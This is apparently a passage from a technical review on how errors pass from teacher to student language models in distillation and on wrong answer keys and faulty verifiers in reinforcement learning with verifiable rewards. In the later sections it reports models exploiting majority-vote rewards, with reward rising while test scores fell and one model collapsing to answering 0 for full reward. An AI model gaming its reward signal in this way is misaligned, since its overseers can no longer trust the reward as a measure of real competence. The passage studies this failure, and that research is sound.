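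A student's existing knowledge can also protect it from a teacher's false facts. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts that were new to it, and it learned the new ones more slowly. According to Kalai and colleagues, fine-tuning on new information at first reduced the model's false answers and later increased them. The new facts in that experiment were true, but a student has no obvious way to tell whether a new claim is true. Stopping training early would therefore probably prevent it from learning some true facts as well as some false ones.

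But students can lose earlier knowledge during distillation. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly by majority vote before distillation but got wrong afterwards. On factual questions, the paper attributes many of these failures to overconfidence passed on by the teacher. The right answer often still appeared among a student's 16 attempts but no longer won the vote. Because the paper covers only failures, it does not show how common they are.

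Earlier knowledge doesn't protect a student that has already learned the same falsehood as its teacher. Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in 2021 that language models reproduce common human misconceptions. Their test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones.

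Kalai and colleagues report that *post-training*, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, has since reduced errors of this kind. But a high TruthfulQA score from a recent model would be weak evidence of this improvement, because the questions and answers have been public for years and may be in the model's training text. Post-training probably helps most with misconceptions that are well known enough for developers to look for.

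### How often models repeat a mistake

An answer that a model gives 95 times in 100 is usually right. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, about a third of which ask for dates. They put each question to several OpenAI models 100 times and compared how often the most common answer occurred with how often it was correct. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for o1-preview, the best calibrated model, accuracy roughly equalled frequency.

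Even a perfectly calibrated model repeats some errors. Of the answers it gives 95 times in 100, one in twenty is wrong. This is difficult to measure precisely with SimpleQA, because about 3% of its questions are faulty, by its creators' estimate. The creators also kept only questions for which at least one of four trial answers, mostly from versions of GPT-4, was wrong, so errors are probably rarer on everyday questions.

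Repeated errors seem to make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

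The model may repeat some of these errors less consistently than the one about the architect's birthday, because Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes a model's most likely answer more frequent. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time and a single alternative otherwise. At 0.5, it gives the wrong answer 94% of the time, and the chance that all 15 samples contain that answer rises from 4% to about 40%.

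A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again after a distracting introduction. In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project, and in another, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students prepare for a test. Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, the model's certainty in 10% to 40% of its wrong answers was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) uses a similar method and reports 9% to 43%.

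These confident errors were partly systematic. For Llama on trivia questions, the sets of confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size. But Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out cases like the architect's, where the model has learned a wrong answer as the truth. The distinction matters for distillation because a developer can expose a mistake caused by the introduction if they ask the question in several ways, but a false belief that the teacher has learned may well survive rewording.

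Asking a model how confident it is does not solve the problem either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones across model families. Its tests included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. In one DeepSeek configuration, average confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

### What repeated sampling misses

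Many methods for detecting false answers ask the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. In *semantic entropy*, a program groups answers that mean the same thing and computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. The composer's 100 answers give an entropy of 3.70 and the architect's give 0.25. If the teacher had given the architect's *true* birthday 95 times and other dates in the same proportions, the entropy would also be 0.25.

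Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*) designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. The researchers state that the method does not help with consistent errors learned from training data. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method's average AUROC (also called AUC, where guessing scores 0.5) was 0.79.

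Tan and colleagues tested detectors on each kind of error separately, using four models and two sets of questions. The table shows the range of AUROC values. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise errors from a model's internal features. Here, its training and test questions came from the same set.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
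| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe of the model itself | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe of another model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy performs poorly almost by definition, since self-consistent errors are those with no disagreement between samples. The probe results show that a model's internal features contain some evidence of its repeated errors, and that a second model's features add to it. The second model helps because the two often make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. However, training the probes requires correct answers.

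Filtering distillation data by agreement can remove correct labels and keep false ones. A developer who keeps only questions with low entropy discards the composer's birthday, for which the teacher's most common answer was right, and keeps the architect's, for which it was wrong. The filter will usually make the labels more accurate on average, but further samples from the same teacher cannot correct the errors that remain.

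### Measurements of transfer

Most direct measurements of what a student model picks up from a language-model teacher concern faulty translations, memorised passages or true facts. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained students on a teacher's translations (hard labels) and compared them with models of the same size trained on the original human translations. Across five language pairs, the students translated better on average, but they got stuck repeating a phrase 31% more often. The increase varied widely between pairs, with none for Polish to English. The students also produced 14% more translations that recurred for unrelated sentences.

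Dankers and Raunak then looked at the 10,000 translations the teacher was least confident about. The students reproduced very few of them, and their own translations were better. This resembles the contrast between the composer and the architect, because the students mostly failed to copy the teacher where its confidence was low. But a teacher is probably least confident about unusual sentences, and translations of those may be hard for any student to reproduce, so low confidence may not be the reason the students failed to copy them.

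Soft labels pass on less of a teacher's memorised text than hard labels do. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with 12 billion parameters and students with 1.4 billion on the same million web passages. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 of its tokens (words or parts of words), produced exactly the next 50. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that models of the student's size did not memorise on their own. Students trained on soft labels memorised 18 of these, and students trained on hard labels memorised 2.7 times as many. These counts may greatly understate how many facts a student copies from its teacher, because it can learn a date without reproducing the passage that contains it.

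In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) sorted questions about true facts into fifths by the entropy, or uncertainty, of a teacher's prediction for the first token of the answer. A smaller model trained only on ordinary text had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth with the lowest entropy, but only 5% in the fifth with the highest. The facts a student still has to learn are therefore mostly those on which the teacher's predictions give the least guidance.

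They then calculated what happens when the teacher's soft labels and the text each have a weight of one half. For the facts with the highest entropy, the push towards the right answer was only about half as strong as with the text alone. One would expect this if the teacher gives the right answer almost no probability, because the whole push then comes from the text, at half weight. An unsure teacher can therefore slow down the student's learning of the right answer, even though it may not teach the student a particular false one.

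As a remedy, He and colleagues use soft labels only for tokens where the teacher's entropy is low, and train on the text everywhere else. Students trained this way kept about 97% of the factual recall that training on text alone produced, and were much better at reasoning. The method works because the teacher's confident predictions are right more often. It would use the document's correct birthday for the composer, but would probably use the teacher's false date for the architect instead of the document's.

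*Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025), which proposes using soft labels to reduce false answers, likewise warns that a student may inherit the faults of a teacher that gives false answers.

### Comparing repeated and scattered falsehoods

None of these studies compares repeated false facts with scattered ones. In the closest test with deliberately wrong answers, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* replaced answers to reading questions with random ones. Llama-2's F1 score fell from 85.7 to 79.0 when 20% of the answers were wrong and to 52.2 at 30%, but, oddly, only to 73.9 at 40%. The passages contained the right answers, so the model did not have to recall them, and the test did not include repeated false facts for comparison.

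A direct experiment could use 10,000 invented people. Researchers would first teach the student the true birthdays of half of them. The teacher's answers would be right 30% of the time for every person. For half of the people whose birthdays the student had been taught, and half of the others, the wrong answers would all be a single false date per person. For everyone else, the wrong answers would be spread over many dates. Separate students would train on soft labels, on the teacher's most common answer, and on one random answer per person. The researchers would ask each student for the birthdays in new wording and count how often it gave the teacher's false date, compared with a student that had never seen the teacher's answers.

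When the student did not already know a person's birthday, the outcome can be predicted from how often the teacher gives each answer. Students trained on soft labels or on the teacher's most common answer should learn the correct date when the teacher's errors are scattered, and the false one when the teacher repeats the same error. Students trained on one random answer should be wrong about 70% of the time in both cases. These frequencies are not enough to predict what happens to birthdays the student already knew. A further version of the experiment could add documents with the true dates and measure how many are needed to outweigh each kind of error.

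## Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

A student that trains on the architect's false birthday learns to write that date even if it would never have produced it on its own. A wrong label has a narrower effect in reinforcement learning. The student writes its own answers, a program rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. The wrong label therefore matters only if the student already gives that wrong answer sometimes.

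*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* applies this method to questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The model writes several solutions to each question, and a program called a *verifier* compares their final answers with an answer key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used version, the program then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group. If $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation, the solution's *advantage* is

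$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### One group of eight solutions

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12. The model writes eight solutions, of which three end in 12, four in 15 and one in 20. The advantages depend on the key:

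| Answer key | Solutions ending in 12 | Solutions ending in 15 | Solution ending in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 15 (the model's favourite wrong answer) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 20 (a wrong answer the model rarely gives) | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 731 (a random number) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In reinforcement learning, the key 731 has no effect, but the key 15 reinforces the model's mistake and makes the correct answer less probable. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the model towards whichever key it was given.

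Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key *inactive* if the model never produces it and *active* if it does. They trained a model with four billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive keys they used strings that the model was unlikely to write, and for active keys they used wrong answers that the model had just given. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests, where the untrained model scored 24.8:

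| Share of wrong keys | Inactive keys | Active keys |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The last row fits the worked example well. With 720 inactive keys, the 80 correct ones still raised the score by 11 points, whereas 720 active keys left the model worse than before training. At noise rates between 30% and 70%, though, the two kinds of key differed by less than two points. The difference was clearer on three tests outside mathematics, where the model averaged 57.2 with inactive keys and 49.1 with active ones at a noise rate of 50%. Inactive keys also did harm, and raising their share from 10% to 30% lowered the score by almost six points. Having fewer useful questions doesn't explain this drop well, because going from 30% to 90% lowered the score by only another 2.5 points.

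In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) present a stronger challenge to the idea that random keys do nothing. They replaced every key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its accuracy before training. One possible reason is that a random key sometimes matches the model's answer by accident. In a group of 16 solutions, a single accidental match has an advantage of +3.87, and the other 15, including any correct ones, have −0.26. When most groups produce no signal, these matches supply nearly all of the training signal. Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the keys were much harder to match by accident, and there were always some correct keys.

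### Are models robust to wrong keys?

Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes training as robust to moderate noise, while Zhu and Kang (2026) call noise destructive.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
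| Questions | mathematics (Skywork-OR1), science (SCP) and graph puzzles (Reasoning Gym), usually 2,048 | mathematics (DeepScaleR), 12,769 with wrong keys |
| Wrong key | the model's most frequent wrong answer in 96 attempts | a wrong answer from the model |
| Check that the key is wrong | the training verifier | GPT-5 Pro, a verifier, a GPT-5 judge and manual samples |
| Solutions per group | 8 | 16 |
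| Scoring | average of 16 answers at temperature 1 | one answer at temperature 0 |

With 30% of the keys wrong, most of the models in Rahman and colleagues' study scored close to those trained on the original keys. Rahman and colleagues plot these results without giving exact scores. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the keys wrong, but Llama models did worse on these subjects from 50% onwards, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

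Zhu and Kang's model scored 1.5 points lower than with clean training when 10% of the answer keys were wrong, and the gap grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. In their main comparison, a model trained entirely on wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower than one trained on clean data on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. The model trained on wrong keys also did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

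Part of the disagreement is about which noise rates matter. A loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise could count as "close to clean", and Zhu and Kang's most alarming figures are for keys that are all wrong. They were responding to a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, in which a model trained on supposedly wrong keys came within five points of clean training on MATH-500. When Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of those keys, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the verifier had failed to match the right answer because it was written in a different notation. Their full check removed 16.4% of the keys.

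Rahman and colleagues relied only on their training verifier, so some of their wrong keys may also have been right. If 16.4% of them were again right, the nominal 30% noise rate would really be 25%, and the 70% rate would be 59%. The share of right keys could well be higher, because an answer that a model gives often and a verifier rejects could plausibly be a correct answer in unusual notation. Still, right keys counted as wrong would have to be very common to explain the whole difference.

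The choice of model doesn't explain it either, because Zhu and Kang used a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, the kind Rahman and colleagues found most robust.

A more promising explanation is that such models need very few correct keys. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on MATH-500 after training on only eight questions with correct keys, and using 2,048 questions made little difference. With 30% wrong keys, over 1,400 of the 2,048 questions still have their original key. The scoring temperature may matter too. At temperature 1, a model can gain simply by giving its most probable answer more consistently, whether it was trained on clean or noisy keys. Scoring at temperature 0 excludes this gain, so damage from the wrong keys may be easier to see.

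Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate five times as high as Rahman and colleagues did, and left out the small penalty that Rahman and colleagues applied for moving away from the original model. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so I can't say how much each contributes.

### How correct keys help with wrongly keyed questions

A wrong key can reward a mistake on one question while the model learns to avoid that mistake from correct keys on other questions. Yang and colleagues found that when half of the keys were active wrong ones, the model's most common answer became right more often early in training on both correctly and wrongly keyed questions. Later, its accuracy on the wrongly keyed questions fell behind. Similarly, image classifiers often learn shared patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels.

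Yang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the right answer gains on the wrong key as long as the share of wrong keys is below

$$\frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}.$$

$G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly keyed questions, and $\gamma$ measures how much learning on one question helps with another. If the advantages are equally large and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The theorem also assumes that the model initially gives the right answer more often than the wrong key. The worked example violates this assumption, because the model wrote the wrong key, 15, four times and the right answer, 12, only three times.

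The differences between Rahman and colleagues' models fit this account. Llama earned almost the same reward during mathematics training regardless of what share of the answer keys was wrong, so it evidently fitted wrong keys about as easily as right ones. Even when its answers were correct, its written reasoning often did not support them, which suggests that it had learned answers rather than methods it could apply to other problems.

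The researchers then trained a Llama model further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model then improved on the mathematics tests even when 70% of the answer keys were wrong. A model fine-tuned on worked solutions without the extra mathematical text did not improve meaningfully at that noise rate. So a model's tolerance for wrong keys depends strongly on what it learned beforehand.

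When no correct keys are left, no key counters the model's mistakes. Zhu and Kang's model received on average 149% more reward on wrong keys than on clean ones, because the wrong keys came from its own errors. Its answers also became less varied, and the share of questions it solved when given several attempts fell by up to 6.1 points compared with before training. Zhu and Kang attribute this to confirmation bias, which also entrenches errors in self-training.

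Human mistakes in answer keys can do similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a collection that pairs questions about databases with the code that answers them, and found that 372 of the keys were wrong. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original keys than on the corrected ones. Many of these errors presumably come from natural misreadings of ambiguous questions, which a model is likely to share.

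### Verifiers that err by chance

Even with a perfect key, a verifier can make mistakes. It may reject 12/36 when the key is 1/3, which is a *false negative*, or accept a wrong solution, which is a *false positive*. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat both as random events. A wrong solution passes with probability $f_+$ and a right one fails with probability $f_-$, regardless of what the solution contains. They replace the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

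$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f_+}{1 - f_+ - f_-}.$$

With $f_+ = 0.1$ and $f_- = 0.2$, this is $(\tilde r - 0.1)/0.7$. An accepted solution now gets $0.9/0.7 = 1.286$ and a rejected one gets $-0.1/0.7 = -0.143$. The averages come out correctly:

$$\text{right solution: } 0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1,$$
$$\text{wrong solution: } 0.1 \times 1.286 - 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0.$$

Dividing by 0.7 roughly doubles the reward's variance. GRPO would also undo the correction. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves the advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards directly instead of comparing them within the group.

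The second method needs only the false-negative rate, $f_-$. It gives accepted solutions a weight of $f_-$ and rejected ones a weight of $f_- - 1$. In the example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then $0.8\times0.2 - 0.2\times0.8 = 0$ for right solutions and $0.1\times0.2 - 0.9\times0.8 = -0.7$ for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong solutions less probable, which leaves more probability for right ones.

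With random errors at these rates, Qwen and Llama models trained with either method did nearly as well as with error-free verification. The gains with a real verifier were smaller. Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck some of the rejected solutions to estimate the false-negative rate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41.1 with the uncorrected verifier to 43.1 with the second method.

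### A threshold for learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask when an uncorrected verifier is good enough. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of wrong ones. These are also the average rewards of right and wrong solutions. Since GRPO subtracts the same mean from both and divides by the same standard deviation, their average advantages differ by

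$$\frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{s}.$$

The direction of learning depends on the verifier's true positive rate (TPR), the share of right solutions it accepts, minus its false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong solutions it accepts. If the difference is positive, right solutions become more common until they take over, and noise affects only how fast this happens. If it is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, wrong solutions take over. With a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.1 and half of the solutions right, the difference in advantage between right and wrong solutions is 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks with artificial verifier errors, and accuracy on new tasks rose when TPR minus FPR was positive and fell when it was negative.

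The threshold doesn't predict every result, though. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, the verifier rejected 5% of correct solutions in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong ones. TPR was above FPR for every format, but uncorrected training lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6. Training with their two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. The verifier used a hash of the text to set each verdict, so the same solution always got the same verdict. As with the teacher whose errors depended on a checksum, fixed errors behaved like random ones as long as the student could not predict them.

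The corrections and the threshold both assume one false-positive rate for all wrong solutions, so they don't cover errors tied to a particular wrong answer. Suppose a verifier accepts the correct answer, 12, in 80% of cases and the wrong answer 15 in 95%, but never accepts 20. In the group of eight, the five wrong solutions have an average acceptance rate of 76%, so TPR minus FPR is 0.04 and the theory predicts slow learning. But 15 earns more reward on average than 12, so training favours 15. As the other wrong answers disappear, FPR rises towards 95% and the difference falls towards −0.15.

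A wrong key is an extreme case. With the key 15, the verifier accepts none of the right solutions and four of the five wrong ones, so TPR minus FPR is −0.8. If 30% of the keys were wrong in this way and every group had the same mix of solutions, TPR would be 70% and FPR 24% across the whole dataset. The average difference would be +0.46, even though training would reward the mistake on 30% of the questions. Correcting the reward doesn't help on those questions, because an accepted solution still earns more than a rejected one.

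Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' second method on mathematics with half of the answer keys wrong, giving it the true noise rates. It did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. Four other methods did no better, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training with clean keys. A correction based on average error rates fails when errors are concentrated on particular items, as does loss correction with a table of class-to-class error rates.

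### Rewarding the majority answer

Without an answer key, developers can use the model's own most common answer as the key. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, a model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average accuracy at temperature 1 is 48%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 60%.

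The model could make this gain without learning any mathematics. Before training, it would have scored 60% by always choosing its most common answer, just as a low temperature improved the chess models. On the 40 questions where the majority is wrong, the chance of a right answer falls from 30% to zero. In the group of eight, the majority answer is 15, so the advantages are the same as with the worst key in the table.

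Real training can do better than this if what the model learns from one question helps it answer others. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, majority rewards raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 24.8 to 36.9, a slightly larger gain than it made when trained with half of the answer keys wrong.

Over longer training, Rahman and colleagues found that only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains, on mathematics and science. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct earned more and more reward on mathematics while its test scores fell. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to unrelated questions. In one solution it correctly worked out that a mixture needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Every solution in the group gave the same answer, so each earned the full reward. All the advantages are then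 zero, and the reward no longer changes the model.

Yang and colleagues use majority answers more selectively, to correct wrong keys. After an initial period of ordinary training, their program replaces a key with the majority answer only if that answer has been gaining support and matches the most common majority answer from earlier rounds. With half of the keys wrong, the replacements raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive keys and from 35.5 to 41.9 for active ones. More than 90% of the majority answers that met both conditions were correct.

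With 90% active wrong keys, the method reached 25.1, about the same as the untrained model. A wrong answer that training keeps rewarding also gains support and stays the same from round to round, so it can pass both tests.
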